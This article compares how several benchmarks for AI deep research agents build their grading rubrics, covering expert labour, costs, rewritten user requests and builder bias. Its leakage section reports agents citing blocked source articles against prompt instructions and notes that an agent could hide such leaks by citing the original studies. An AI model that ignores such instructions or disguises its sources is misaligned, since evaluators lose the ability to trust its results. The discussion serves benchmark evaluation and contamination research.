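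Some questions, however, have no answer to look up. Sharma and colleagues rate each of their 101 tasks by how much it leaves open, and 17 are in the highest class. Their example of this class is a person who wants to change to a career with good prospects and asks what to consider. A rubric can't name the right career, but it can require the report to discuss training costs or ask about the person's skills. Such criteria are coarse because the question is. A benchmark builder who insisted on self-contained criteria would have to drop such questions, although people surely ask them. Coarse criteria are avoidable only where a definite answer exists and the writer didn't look it up.

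### Specialists from four professions

Three other benchmarks got deeper knowledge into their criteria by staying within a few fields. *ProfBench* (Wang, Jung and colleagues, 2025) covers chemistry, physics, finance and consulting, with 20 tasks in each. Its 38 writers came from eight countries. About 45% had a doctorate and 18% an MBA, and the others had related degrees and work experience. On average, the writers had worked for just over five years since their last degree. They had to pass a test of their expertise before starting, and nobody could contribute more than five tasks.

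Each writer handled a task from start to finish. They thought of something they might ask a junior colleague to do, wrote 15 to 60 criteria with a reason for each, and graded reports from three models against them. Reviewers from the same field had to approve every stage. They flagged 41.4% of the criteria as needing improvement at some point, which suggests that even people who know their subject often need more than one attempt to write a good criterion. As in ResearchRubrics, nobody was allowed to use a language model.

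The tasks are demanding. One asks for an investment memo on the International Finance Facility for Immunisation, a body that raises money for vaccines on the capital markets. One criterion requires the memo to state that a breach of the facility's liquidity policy could hurt its credit rating. A judge can look for that statement without knowing any finance, but whoever wrote the criterion needed to know quite a lot to be aware of the point and think it worth including. Wang, Jung and colleagues asked for criteria that work on their own, and they give the judge neither web access nor the original question.

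Other specialists could apply the criteria consistently. Two more people with the same training marked 1,127 of the verdicts again, and the agreement was 0.912 on Fleiss' kappa. This is a version of Cohen's kappa for more than two people, and 1 means perfect agreement.

Surprisingly, the recorded hours give no sign that specialists are slower at writing criteria. A ProfBench writer spent 10 to 20 hours on a task, and the 7,347 verdicts on three reports per task imply about 31 criteria per task. That makes 20 to 39 minutes per criterion, including the time spent marking reports but not the reviewers' time. ResearchRubrics needed 65 minutes per criterion with all three people's time counted, so the two figures aren't quite comparable. But according to Wang, Jung and colleagues, specialists such as physicists with a doctorate and industry experience are hard to find, and the hourly rate often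 had to exceed what they earn in their regular jobs.

Relying on specialists also makes the questions less like everyday ones. Wang, Jung and colleagues criticise the first DeepResearch Bench for asking how Netflix managed to adapt *One Hundred Years of Solitude*, because an educated person could find the answer with a few searches. That may be so, but people do ask this kind of question. ProfBench's own tasks are real in the sense that professionals might delegate them, but few people outside those professions would ever type them.

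### Yes-or-no checks in a consulting benchmark

Asthana and colleagues covered only management consulting. Specialists wrote all 70 tasks, and a senior expert with more than 15 years in the business vetted them. Each task comes with two to four documents, such as spreadsheets and reports, and its own set of yes-or-no checks, called verifiers, which average 14.9 per task. The former consultants use the same five scales from 0 to 3 for every task: data integrity, analytical rigor, relevance and focus, execution precision, and format.

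This divides the rubric into checks for what has a definite answer and scales for what needs expert judgment. The definite answers are also easier to establish than in ResearchRubrics, because the specialists choose the documents and add the traps themselves. If a table and its footnote disagree about a unit, the specialist who wrote the task knows which one is right. But much of the task then becomes careful reading of supplied files, with less of the open web search that deep research agents are marketed for.

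The scoring takes "mandatory" more literally than ResearchRubrics does. With *V* for the percentage of checks passed and *r* for the average on the five scales, the score is

score = ½ × *V* + ½ × (*r* ÷ 3) × 100

but it drops to zero if any of the scales gets a 0. Suppose a report passes 80% of its checks and gets full marks on four scales, but its figures are invented, so it gets 0 for data integrity. The average is 2.4 and the formula gives 40 + 40 = 80. The rule turns this into 0. A client would probably agree with the rule, although it also gives a single grader the power to wipe out a score. A second specialist therefore checks each grade and can change it or send it back.

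The first version of the five scales had seven general criteria and extra ones for each type of task. The senior expert cut it down, partly so that graders wouldn't have to make overlapping judgments. When people do the grading, a longer rubric takes more of the experts' time whenever somebody tests an agent, so it is hard to have both many criteria and expert judges.

### Lawyers and tax specialists who research the answer first

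The information company Thomson Reuters came closest to removing the cause of coarse criteria. Its tests for a language model called Thomson include 53 research questions on law and 48 on tax (Chen, Parker and colleagues, 2026, *Thomson*). Specialists, typically with more than ten years of experience, wrote the questions. Before finalizing the rubric, they researched their own question, then revised the question and criteria together until they matched.

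Each criterion also had to be clear enough for another professional in the same field, with no experience of the particular niche, to mark a report correctly. In one question, a New York employer told a caller that a former employee was bad at the job and unpleasant, and the employee sued for defamation. The published criterion requires the report to state that a pure opinion can't be the subject of a defamation claim, while an opinion that implies unknown facts can. This is more specific than requiring the report to discuss opinions, and a grader with no legal training could apply it.

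The judge marks each criterion as addressed, partially addressed, not addressed or contradicted. The "contradicted" verdict separates reports that get the law wrong from those that leave it out, which a yes-or-no verdict can't do. But both verdicts count as zero, so the score treats false legal advice the same as missing advice. Chen and colleagues treat "helpful" criteria as extra credit, so meeting them raises the score and missing them has no effect. If a report meets 8 of 10 required criteria and 2 of 4 helpful ones, its score is (8 + 2) ÷ (10 + 2), or 83%.

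Chen and colleagues use the rubric to measure only completeness. A separate procedure breaks the report into single claims and checks each against the sources it cites, which catches made-up claims on points that no criterion covers. To combine the measures, they asked experts which one had mattered most to their impression of each of 72 reports. Based on their answers, completeness makes up about 40% of the overall score and support from sources about 35%.

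The benchmark's specialist questions cover only law and tax. Another 100 tasks, on journalism, are synthetic. The company keeps its tests private so that they don't end up in other models' training data. This is sensible, but outsiders can't check the lawyers' criteria for mistakes, as anyone can with the criteria of ResearchRubrics. ProfBench published half of its tasks as a compromise.

The table sets the human-written tasks of the four benchmarks side by side.

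| Benchmark | Tasks | Fields | Who wrote the criteria | Tasks per field |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResearchRubrics | 101 | about ten, from history to shopping | people with a science or engineering background | about 10 |
| ProfBench | 80 | chemistry, physics, finance, consulting | holders of a doctorate, an MBA or similar experience | 20 |
| Consulting benchmark | 70 | management consulting | consulting specialists | 70 |
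| Thomson Reuters | 101 | law, tax | specialists, typically with over ten years' experience | about 50 |

As the writers become more specialised, the number of fields shrinks, while the number of tasks hardly varies. Money alone might not fix that quickly. At ProfBench's rate, covering the 22 fields of the first DeepResearch Bench with 20 tasks each would take about 210 specialists and between 4,400 and 8,800 hours of their time, not including review of the criteria.

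## Construction records: criteria taken from published expert reports

Hiring specialists to research a question before writing its criteria is expensive, but many have already published such research for other reasons. DeepResearch Bench II draws on 132 freely available articles and reports. Li and colleagues had a language model turn each one into a task with a rubric, then had people correct the result. The benchmark has 9,430 criteria, about 71 per task, each containing the finding it checks for.

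### Why checking citations is not enough

A builder could keep coarse criteria and have a model check the citations to guard against false statements. According to the *LongCat-DeepResearch Technical Report* from Meituan's LongCat team, the first DeepResearch Bench has a model extract the statements that come with a web address, fetch each page and decide whether it supports the statement. Li and colleagues object that this measures only how accurately an agent cites, because the page itself may be wrong, and the LongCat team adds the same caution.

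Suppose the price of gold rose 27% last year, but a report gives the rise as 12% and cites a blog with that figure. The statement passes both the citation check and a coarse criterion such as "gives the change in the gold price". The judge can catch the error only if the criterion contains the right number.

Li and colleagues take their criteria from published expert reports. They trust these reports because specialists spent weeks or months on them, and because reviewers, editors and practitioners then had a chance to find mistakes. Those are good reasons to prefer the reports to a blog, but a criterion taken from a publication still measures agreement with that publication. Citation checks also remain useful for claims that the rubric doesn't cover. Combining a rubric with a check of every claim against its source, as the tests for Thomson do, seems sounder than using either method alone.

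### From an earlier benchmark's tasks to 132 articles

To find review reports on the questions in the first DeepResearch Bench, Li and colleagues searched journals, conference proceedings and the publications of companies and governments. They kept only reports whose Creative Commons licence lets others adapt them, at least for non-commercial purposes. From these they picked by hand the ones that met four conditions:

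- The work involved gathering a lot of openly available information.
- The conclusions required substantial synthesis and analysis.
- The findings did not depend on physical experiments, as many in chemistry and biology do.
- Others could reproduce the analysis without complex data mining or machine-learning models whose results vary from run to run.

The last two conditions keep the tasks fair. An agent with a search tool can't run a chemistry experiment, so a criterion requiring a new experimental result would only test whether the agent found the paper that reports it.

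### How a model turns an article into a task

Under the instructions that Li and colleagues published, the model receives a passage from the article as the "reference answer" and works out a question that the passage would answer. It then writes between 50 and 200 criteria. If it arrives at too many, it has to narrow the task and keep the criteria, so the high number of criteria per task is partly a result of the instructions.

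One rule is that each criterion must be atomic, meaning it checks a single fact or inference. The instructions include a bad example that combines the cancer drug axitinib, an explanation of how it works and a second treatment. The model should split this into separate criteria, such as "Mentions Axitinib" and another requiring the report to explain that the drug relieves a lack of oxygen and so makes immunotherapy more effective. If the criteria were combined, a judge would have no correct verdict for a report that names the drug but explains it wrongly.

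A criterion also has to be self-contained. It must state findings rather than topics, as in the example about labor loss, and clearly identify any study it cites. A criterion that begins "Gilbert (2016) reported…" is bad because a judge may not know which study it refers to. The good version gives the study's title and journal, along with its finding that 4.8% of viruses contain genetic sequences from their hosts. Every important number needs its own criterion, and the model may allow a margin of error only for values that an agent has to calculate.

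The instructions give the model two worked examples to imitate, but these don't always follow the rules. In one, a task about the museum scholar Peter van Mensch, the first criterion requires a report to state two facts, that he was born in 1947 and that he is Dutch. Of the 89 criteria, 38 each name one of his publications. An agent that finds his bibliography can meet all 38 at once, and one that misses it loses 43% of the score. The rubric therefore measures far fewer than 89 separate things. The task also asks for a complete list of works, but the rubric's list stops in 2004, apparently because the source passage did.

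In the finished benchmark, an average task has about 53 criteria for information recall, 13 for analysis and 6 for presentation. Since every criterion has equal weight, information recall makes up about three quarters of the score.

### Testing the criteria on their own source

Models make things up, especially when they work with long texts, so Li and colleagues checked for criteria with no basis in the source report. They had the judge grade each report against the criteria that the model had extracted from it. If the report met fewer than 90% of either the recall criteria or the analysis criteria, the model wrote the task and its rubric again.

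This test is sensible and easy to run. If an article doesn't meet a criterion that supposedly came from it, either the criterion includes something that isn't in the article or the judge made a mistake. But a task with 53 recall criteria can pass with five failures. The test also can't detect when the criteria omit a finding or include a trivial detail. If the article contains an error, the matching criterion passes, because the article is both the source of the criterion and the text that the judge grades.

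To address these problems, annotators first removed redundant or illogical criteria and clarified the wording. Specialists from the fields in the benchmark then spent more than 400 hours reviewing and discussing all the tasks. They checked that the recall criteria were essential or at least useful for the task, agreed with the article and relied only on public data. They required the analysis criteria to involve actual reasoning and a conclusion that helps answer the question. They also looked for important points that the model had left out, although a reviewer who starts from a finished list may well miss some.

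### What 2.5 minutes per criterion leaves out

The expert review was fast:

400 hours × 60 ÷ 9,430 criteria ≈ 2.5 minutes per criterion

Sharma and colleagues needed 65 minutes per criterion for ResearchRubrics. At that rate, the same number of criteria would have taken roughly 10,000 hours, or 25 times as long.

| | ResearchRubrics | DeepResearch Bench II |
|---|---|---|
| Reported work | over 2,800 hours, all human labor | over 400 hours, expert review only |
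| Time per task | 28 hours | 3 hours |
| Time per criterion | 65 minutes | 2.5 minutes |

The comparison exaggerates the time saved. The 400 hours don't include searching for articles, checking licences or the annotators' revisions, for which Li and colleagues give no hours. The criteria also differ in size. A criterion that names one publication takes less thought than one that requires examples from five areas of society. Time per task is a better comparison, and that ratio is about nine to one.

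The largest omission is the work of writing the source reports. If each report took one person four 40-hour weeks, the 132 reports took about 21,000 hours. That is more than two hours per criterion, which is more time per criterion than ResearchRubrics needed. Four weeks is probably too low for many of the reports. The article on quantum simulators, for example, has 37 authors. Li and colleagues could use this work for free because universities, governments and other employers had already paid for it.

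Building a benchmark this way still saves work, but it depends on a supply of suitable reports. Another 132 tasks would require another 132 articles that specialists had chosen to write and publish under the right licence.

Three hours per task is enough for a specialist to read an article and compare about 71 criteria with it, but not to check independently whether the article is right. The benchmark therefore depends on the quality of the original peer review.

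### Which questions have a published answer

The filters keep all 22 fields but change what the questions in them are about. The travel and fashion articles, for example, seem to cover topics that people rarely have in mind when they ask a chatbot about those fields. The source articles are listed in blocks that match the number of tasks per field, which indicates where each one belongs. The three travel articles appear to be about how weather and climate change affect outdoor recreation in the United States, how tourists are distributed around the northern Mediterranean, and how airports are linked to the regional economy in Jiangsu, China. The two fashion and beauty articles cover the use of orthodontics across demographic groups and laser treatment for melasma, a condition that causes dark patches on the skin.

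The problem comes partly from the first DeepResearch Bench, whose tasks are at doctoral level. The need for a published report makes it worse. More than 50 of the 132 titles contain the word "review" or "survey". Such articles mostly summarise what researchers know about a subject, and few help a particular person decide what to buy or where to go.

A benchmark can also lose tasks to licence restrictions after it is finished. According to the project page by Li and colleagues, 129 of the source articles allow commercial use with attribution, one has no restrictions and two forbid commercial use. Mercor's leaderboard has 9,287 criteria and 130 tasks, two fewer than the original. Mercor is a company, so it probably dropped the two tasks whose source articles forbid commercial use.

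### Questions written backwards from their answers

The model's instructions are in tension. It has to imitate an ordinary user who isn't an expert and doesn't know the field's methods, but it also has to specify exactly how a report should organise important data, down to the columns of a table, because otherwise a judge couldn't compare the report with the article.

The second worked example puts precision first. The task, drawn from an article on the benchmark's source list, is about sense amplifiers, the circuits that read data from memory chips. It names 13 designs by abbreviation and requires a table with five columns. Only someone who already knew most of the outline of the answer could write this request. One criterion requires a design's components to be listed as "6 TR + SA", so an agent that understood the circuit but counted its parts by a different convention could fail.

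Building tasks backwards from published reports also leads to date limits. The LongCat team describes a task that asks for a review of methods for managing investment portfolios with AI, up to April 2024. The limit keeps the criteria valid, but a user asking about this subject in late 2026 would also want to know about the two and a half years since then. An agent that includes newer research gets no credit for it and may have less space for the older work it needs to cover.

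The team also reports that LongCat-DeepResearch missed some of the criteria for this task, including ones on Treynor and CPPI. Treynor was an economist known for a measure of investment returns relative to market risk, and CPPI is a rule for moving money between safe and risky assets. The team summarises the request as asking for classical theories and for methods of optimising and rebalancing a portfolio. A specialist might reasonably include both items or leave one out to make room for something else, but the rubric follows the choice made in one article.

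### When a sound report reaches other findings

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) built *RubricAtlas* from 3,079 Chinese financial research reports and found that a single report typically covers only about half of the questions that recur across reports of its type. A rubric based on one report omits the questions that report doesn't cover, so an agent gets no credit for answering them.

Experts who work from the same material may also organise it differently. Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *TaxoBench* using published surveys of AI research, each of which sorts the papers it cites into a tree of categories. Two people sorted the papers from ten of the surveys without copying the published trees. Their groupings agreed with each other at only 23%, on a measure where 0 is chance and 100% means identical groups. Language models' groupings agreed with the published ones at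 36%. On a second measure, which compares the names of the categories above each paper, the people came much closer to the published surveys than the models did. So people shared some ideas about how to describe the field but grouped its papers very differently. A benchmark that treats one published grouping as correct will mark down other reasonable ones.

DeepResearch Bench II is less exposed to this than TaxoBench because most of its criteria concern facts. Its instructions also let the model avoid the more subjective parts of an article. But its analysis criteria still check whether a report's conclusions resemble the article's.

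Li and colleagues interpret the agents' low scores as a gap between agents and human experts. Measuring that gap would require the score of a second expert who answered the same question without seeing the source report. The 90% test doesn't provide this, because it grades each report against its own contents. The source list would allow a rough version of the experiment, since it contains pairs of articles on closely related subjects, such as two on metals for the wiring inside computer chips. A judge could grade each article against the other's criteria. The tasks may differ in scope, which would lower the scores somewhat, but if good published reviews also scored poorly, much of the agents' shortfall would be due to the choice of source report.

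### Leakage

An agent searching the web may find the article that the task came from and copy its findings without doing the research. Open licences make this more likely, because the articles that a benchmark builder can legally adapt are also free for any agent to read.

Li and colleagues couldn't control the search tools of most agents they tested, because these were closed commercial products. Instead, they listed the blocked sources in the prompt and told the agent not to use them. They admit that this can't guarantee the agent will avoid those sources and may change how well it performs. One possible reason for the change is that a title can reveal part of the answer. For example, an agent that reads the title "Televisuality on a Global Scale: Netflix's Local-Language Strategy" in the source list learns which part of Netflix's business the expert thought worth discussing.

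The second defence comes during grading. The judge gives a criterion 1 if the report meets it, 0 if the report doesn't mention it, and −1 if the report mentions it in a sentence that cites the blocked article. Criteria graded −1 earn no credit but still count in the total. Suppose a report has the right content for 35 of 70 criteria, but relies on the blocked article for five of them. Its score falls from 35/70 (50%) to 30/70 (43%). Li and colleagues write that they "excluded" such cases from the score. If that meant removing the five criteria from the rubric, the score would be 30/65 (46%), but keeping them in the total fits better with their definition of the score as the share of criteria passed.

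They also measured how often each agent broke the rule.

| Agent | Leakage rate |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max | 13.20% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.54% |
| OpenAI o3 | 2.67% |
| Tongyi | 2.32% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.90% |
| Doubao | 1.64% |
| Perplexity | 0.85% |
| Grok | 0.24% |

The paper gives an average of 3.64%, which is the average without Gemini 3 Pro. For all eight agents it is 3.42%.

Li and colleagues consider these rates fairly low, but the rates seem to be shares of all criteria, including the many that the reports never addressed. Qwen's agent earned credit for about 39% of the criteria, and another 13% would have counted if it hadn't cited the blocked article. On this reading, about a quarter of the content that met the criteria in its reports cited the blocked article. For Grok, the share is less than 1%.

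The true rates could be higher, because the judge checks only what a report cites. An agent can read the source article, follow its references and cite the original studies instead. This hides the leak, though scholars consider it good practice. The judge also misses leaks when an agent copies a finding without any citation.

In TaxoBench, agents were given only a topic and weren't told to avoid the survey behind the task, and they retrieved it in 119 of 504 runs (24%). Zhang and colleagues point out that retrieving the survey doesn't directly affect an agent's score, since the survey isn't on its own list of papers to find. An agent could still have copied the survey's bibliography, but few seem to have done so thoroughly, since even the best agent found only 21% of the papers that the experts had cited.

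Search logs would show contamination more reliably than citations. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used them in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* to study six sets of short-answer medical questions. They distinguish between searches that turn up traces of the benchmark, pages that contain the question or its original context, and pages that contain both the question and the answer. When Tongyi's agent found a page with both, its accuracy was above 95% on most of the sets, but the overall effect on scores was at most 4%. Gemini's agent visited pages with both the question and the answer for 60 of 100 sampled questions from one medical exam.

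In this scheme, an agent that finds the article behind a question still has to work out which fact the question is about, so finding the article is a milder problem than finding the answer. In DeepResearch Bench II, finding the article amounts to finding the answers, because it contains nearly everything the rubric asks for. The 4% therefore can't serve as an estimate for report benchmarks, where one page may answer dozens of criteria. Wang, Zhang and colleagues ran their main experiments on Tongyi's agent because researchers can see every search it makes and every page it reads. They recommend that evaluators use isolated search environments and that agents' search records be open to inspection.

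*RubricAtlas* is more reassuring, with no detectable gain in score when agents came across the title of the report behind their task. Wang, Wang and colleagues looked for these titles in the search results and pages of 980 runs and found them in 53 (5.4%). The agents' reports from those runs scored 0.7 points lower than expected, with a 95% interval from −3.5 to +2.1. The prompt barred agents from using other institutions' conclusions as evidence, which may have helped prevent a gain. With only 53 cases, a gain of up to two points remains possible.

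A more important difference is that RubricAtlas's criteria, typically drawn from a pool of 30 reports, specify which analyses a report should contain, such as a comparison with named competitors, but not what they should conclude. Finding one of the source reports helps an agent less because it doesn't contain the answers to a fixed list. But the judge can't use the criteria to tell whether the comparison is correct, and Wang, Wang and colleagues state that their completeness score doesn't measure correctness. Self-contained criteria from a single article let a judge catch false statements, but they also make that article extremely useful to an agent that finds it.

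Li and colleagues recommend that developers block the source articles in the search tool. To make this possible, the public dataset lists the title, authors and web addresses of each task's source. It also contains the tasks and all the criteria, and has been available since February 2026, so a thorough block must now also cover copies of the benchmark. Blocking can't remove what a model learned in training. The source articles were on the web before the benchmark existed, and newer models may have learned from the criteria too.

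A strict block creates another difficulty, because some findings may exist only in the blocked article. To deal with this when making training tasks from review articles, the LongCat team searched for other sources for each recall criterion, removed the original article from the results and checked whether the remaining pages supported the complete fact. It revised or dropped criteria without full support. Expert reviewers made sure that DeepResearch Bench II's criteria relied on public data, but Li and colleagues don't report a search of this kind. An agent that obeys the block may therefore be unable to meet some of the criteria.

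## Construction records: tasks taken from user requests

A builder who starts from published reports has the answers and must make up questions to fit them. Companies that run research agents already have questions from users, but nobody has established what a good answer to each one would contain. Perplexity, for example, has received tens of millions of deep research requests. Some requests include personal details that the company can't publish, and others are so vague that two graders would disagree about what to look for. A builder therefore has to change the requests before using them, and *DRACO* describes the changes in enough detail to show their drawbacks.

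### From 1,000 requests to 100 tasks

Perplexity's researchers began with a random sample of 1,000 difficult requests in English from September and October 2025. They counted a request as difficult if the user gave the answer a thumbs-down or showed dissatisfaction afterwards. This is easy to measure but imprecise, because users may also be unhappy with an answer when they worded the request badly. In the researchers' analysis of Perplexity's traffic, requests with more context and a clearer scope tended to succeed, so underspecified requests are probably more common in the sample than in the traffic as a whole.

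A language model then rewrote each request to protect the user's privacy. Its instructions list nearly 30 kinds of personal detail to remove, from names and addresses to vehicle numbers. The same step replaces vague terms with more specific ones, so "recently" may become "within last 30 days" and "best" may become "most cost-effective". In one example from the instructions, a user at a San Francisco startup asks how two language model designs compare on long texts. The rewritten request omits the city and employer, covers efficiency and benchmark results, and limits "latest" to 2024 and 2025.

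Human analysts never saw the raw requests. This protected users' privacy, but it also meant nobody could check whether a rewritten request still matched what the user wanted. Some changes were unrelated to privacy, such as replacing "best" with "most cost-effective", which may change the question.

Next, the request went through six more prompts, each of which could add one thing:

- a professional role for the person asking
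- the form of the answer, such as a market report
- one or two authoritative sources to consult
- a range of dates
- two to four comparable companies or cases
- two to four regions of the world

Another prompt had a model filter the results by three tests. Experts should largely agree on what makes a good answer, the question should have a natural limit, and the difficulty should come from finding or combining information, not from the number of things to deliver. Under the instructions, a limit must actually narrow the answer. A question about the top five private credit funds by assets passes because anyone can rank funds by assets, but one about the top five approaches to a technical problem fails because each expert might choose a different five.

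A request to cite at least two studies fails for the same reason, and the instructions suggest naming the two studies in the question. This makes grading much easier, but the agent no longer has to choose which studies to trust, which is a large part of research.

The researchers drew 100 of the tasks that passed to match the mix of topics in Perplexity's deep research traffic, and in-house experts reviewed them. DRACO's comparison table marks its tasks as human-authored. A person wrote the original version of each task, but a model processed it seven times before the experts reviewed it, and could have changed it each time.

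### How much of a request survives

The paper shows ten requests before and after the six additions. The "before" versions have already been through the privacy step, so they aren't quite what users typed. One of them, a 21-word note about "tax efficient investing with irregular freelance income", became a task of more than 130 words.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| The person | a freelancer with an irregular income | a graphic designer in Toronto, aged 42, who earns 95,000 Canadian dollars and has children aged 8 and 11 |
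| Which accounts | retirement or education | three specific kinds of Canadian account, and whether to use a retirement account for a spouse |
| When to pay in | early, or spread out | the same question, tied to a government grant and the seven years before the elder child starts university |
| Other conditions | none | savings for six months of emergencies, and the most wealth after tax by 2032 |

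The rewritten task keeps the user's two questions, which accounts to use and when to pay in. The short version gives no country, age, salary or number of children, so the model must have made up those details. The user wanted an answer "base on my situation", but the pipeline removed whatever the user had said about that situation and then supplied a different one.

The invented details make the question much easier to grade. Tax rules differ between countries, so an expert can't write a criterion about the right account without knowing which country's rules apply. Once the task specifies that the designer lives in Ontario and earns a certain amount, the expert can look up the tax rate and put it in the rubric. But the new version is also incomplete, because the model added a comparison that the user hadn't asked for and left out details needed to answer it. Whether to pay into a spouse's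 retirement account depends largely on what the spouse earns, and the task doesn't mention a spouse.

Other requests changed much less. A question about who counts as an independent director under NASDAQ stock exchange rules stayed almost the same. A photographer's comparison of three cameras kept all three models and all six points of comparison, though the finished task added that the photographer had a studio career in New York. A request about the industrial automation market changed far more. It named no country or company, but the finished task is about Saudi Arabia and asks for contracts won by Siemens and ABB. The researchers describe such additions as broadening the scope, but here the model narrowed a general question to one country. Rewriting seems to change little in requests that already name specific things, but it may give general ones a new subject.

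The researchers acknowledge that they risk "over-specifying tasks" and losing the natural variety of users' requests. But some people do write long, precise requests, and these tend to get better answers. A user who got a poor answer might well try again with more detail, so the finished tasks may resemble good second attempts, although in a real second attempt the details would come from the user.

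For *DEER*, LG AI Research avoided the problem of rewriting user requests by using only their topics. The researchers classified 5,842 queries to an internal research system by topic, then picked 50 questions with a similar mix of topics from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very difficult questions by specialists. Experts turned these into report tasks, and the answers and explanations that came with the questions helped them specify what a report should contain. This approach put no user's privacy at risk, but the users' queries influenced only the number of tasks in each field.

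### Rubrics for the 100 tasks

None of the requests came with a reliable answer, so Perplexity needed people to write the criteria. Perplexity and The LLM Data Company used the 26 professionals mentioned earlier. One expert drafted each rubric with a model's help, usually in 45 to 60 minutes. Another expert could then ask for changes or recommend dropping the task. Finally, a subject specialist and an AI specialist sent about 10% of the rubrics back to the start of the process.

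The finished rubrics have 39.3 criteria on average.

| What the criteria check | Criteria per task | Of which negative |
|---|---|---|
| Factual accuracy | 20.5 | 0.4 |
| Breadth and depth of analysis | 8.6 | 1.1 |
| Presentation | 5.6 | 1.8 |
| Citations | 4.8 | 0.9 |

If a first draft had about as many criteria as the finished rubric, the expert spent between 70 and 90 seconds on each criterion. That is enough time to read and correct a model's suggestion, but hardly enough to look up an unfamiliar figure. Many of the facts in the first drafts therefore probably came from the model, and the later reviews had to catch its mistakes. The paper doesn't report how long these reviews took.

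The factual criteria fit the definition of self-contained criteria reasonably well. The paper describes them as claims that a report must state correctly, and an example in the judge's instructions requires a profit margin of 17.2% for a particular quarter. But only about one in 50 is negative, so a report will rarely lose points for inventing figures on other matters.

Medicine is an exception because its penalties are much larger. A dangerous recommendation can lose a report 500 points, while no positive criterion is worth more than 20. One such recommendation will therefore nearly always reduce the report's score to zero, the lowest possible score. In other fields, penalties are usually between 10 and 25 points.

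With access to millions of user requests, the researchers could easily find questions. They designed the rewriting and filtering to be automated, so they can produce new tasks whenever they need them. Each new task still needs a rubric, however, and they name reliance on experts as a limit on the benchmark's growth.

### Perplexity as builder and contestant

Perplexity chose the requests, paid for the rubrics, ran the comparison and came first in it. The benchmark also helped with publicity. *Perplexity upgrades Deep Research tool with Claude Opus 4.5 integration* (Çıtak, 2026) covers the release of DRACO alongside an improved version of the company's own agent. Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The AI Deep Research Race Has a New Leaderboard* describes the test as one of "real-world production tasks", but the institute isn't disinterested either, since one of its affiliates co-wrote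 the DRACO paper.

Two features of the construction put Perplexity at a disadvantage, though. The original sample consists of requests that left Perplexity's users dissatisfied, so it leans towards questions the product handled badly. The researchers also ran Perplexity's agent on every task once two experts had agreed on the rubric. If it scored above 90%, the task went back to the first expert, who could make the question harder or the rubric stricter. This happened to about 45% of the tasks.

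This test handicaps Perplexity's own agent. If two agents are equally good but have different strengths, and the builder revises only the tasks on which one of them excels, that agent loses some of its easy points while the other keeps all of its own. Revising the tasks that rival agents found easy would have favoured Perplexity's agent.

The protection has limits. The test doesn't remove easy subjects, since most of the tasks presumably came back with a stricter rubric. It also applies only to the version of the agent the researchers used at the time. In the final results, one version averaged just over 90% on the law tasks, which should have been impossible if the researchers had used that version for the test and it always scored the same. The paper doesn't report whether the experts saw the agent's reports when they revised the rubrics. If they did, they may have added ideas from those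 reports to the rubrics, which would favour Perplexity.

A more serious doubt concerns how the researchers tested Anthropic's Claude Opus models. Anthropic offered no research agent to outside developers, so the researchers gave the models search tools and wrote a prompt that required an explanation, an "Exact Answer" and a level of confidence. This format suits a question like who designed some treehouses at a botanical garden in 2008, which is one of the paper's examples. It suits a market analysis much less well, and a model that follows it may write a shorter and plainer report than the rubric rewards. The researchers attribute Perplexity's lead over the Claude models to the way its agent organises the work, which may be right, but some of the lead could come from the prompt.

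So the tasks probably give Perplexity little unfair advantage and may even have lowered its score, but its margin over Claude is less trustworthy. Rivals have since run the benchmark under their own conditions. In June 2026, systems from Anthropic and MiniMax held the top five places on Steel's leaderboard for *DRACO*, each scored by its own developer with a Claude model as the judge. Perplexity at least published its prompts, tasks and rubrics, so others can find and correct this kind of problem.

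### LifeSearch and its hired users

Tencent's LifeSearch, released in October 2026, starts from requests written by hired crowd workers. Staff can read the original requests and compare them with the finished tasks, which is an advantage over using logs. The team still screened and anonymised the requests.

The requests covered many kinds of work with an AI system, including programming and handling files. A model removed requests that were unclear or unrelated to search. It also removed questions that assume a recent event without describing it, such as why a product has become more expensive lately. People often ask such questions, but an expert can't write a lasting answer without knowing which event the person means.

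The model then deleted instructions to save files or run programs. This prompt tells the model to preserve the author's wording wherever possible, whereas Perplexity's prompts add material. After AI researchers had selected the most suitable requests, annotation experts split each one into two to four subtasks and built the task around a few abilities they wanted to test. For example, to test how an agent handles conflicting evidence, they could require it to compare sources and prioritize official ones. Finally, they rewrote everything as a natural request from someone in a specific situation. The resulting tasks may sound more like a user than DRACO's do, but the experts added some requirements to test the agent rather than because a user wanted them.

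In one published task, somebody with university application spreadsheets due in July 2026 asks for tuition fees and the test scores of admitted students. The task specifies fees for 2024–2025, official data where possible, and clear labels for conflicts and gaps. A person applying in 2026 would presumably care more about current fees, but the older ones are useful because they no longer change. The task belongs to the "everyday facts" domain, which has only 9 of the benchmark's 203 tasks, even though the benchmark is named after life. Most of the other tasks concern companies, markets, policy, technology or academic literature.

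The same experts wrote 4,014 criteria, about 20 per task, and checked the facts in authoritative sources. Wang, Jin and colleagues asked them to specify values, units, dates and margins of error so that the judge wouldn't need to browse. Requests for recommendations may have several good answers, so their criteria cover how well the answer compares options and meets the user's constraints. Any criterion that depends on a particular example is optional unless the request calls for that example.

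About 40% of the criteria name a specific value, event or document, but even some of these wouldn't catch a wrong answer. One task asks for a profile of a software project on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. A criterion requires the report to distinguish two counts of the project's followers and gives 99,065 and about 813 as examples. DeepSeek's agent reported 103,146 and 838 and passed, because the criterion requires only the distinction, not those numbers. Other criteria are coarse. For example, one requires a report on indoor positioning to distinguish the principles of three algorithms, but the criterion doesn't state those principles. A criterion can therefore need no browsing to grade and still not be self-contained.

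Fixed dates cause the same problem here as in DeepResearch Bench II, where agents get no credit for newer research. The GitHub task requires all information to be as of 20 July 2026, but the agent ran in August, when GitHub's interface returned only current figures. The agent said this in its report, and the judge correctly marked the criterion on dates as not met.

Wang, Jin and colleagues also tightened tasks that were too easy and checked those with very low scores for flaws. They don't specify which agents' scores they used. Tencent has an interest in the results too, since it makes two of the 12 agents compared, but these came third and tenth.

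### An hour for each criterion

The team reports more than 4,500 hours of human work:

4,500 hours ÷ 203 tasks ≈ 22 hours per task

4,500 hours ÷ 4,014 criteria ≈ 67 minutes per criterion

| | LifeSearch | ResearchRubrics | DRACO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the tasks | requests from hired workers | forums and brainstorming | logged requests |
| Criteria per task | 20 | 26 | 39 |
| Hours per task | 22 | 28 | about 1, for the first draft only |
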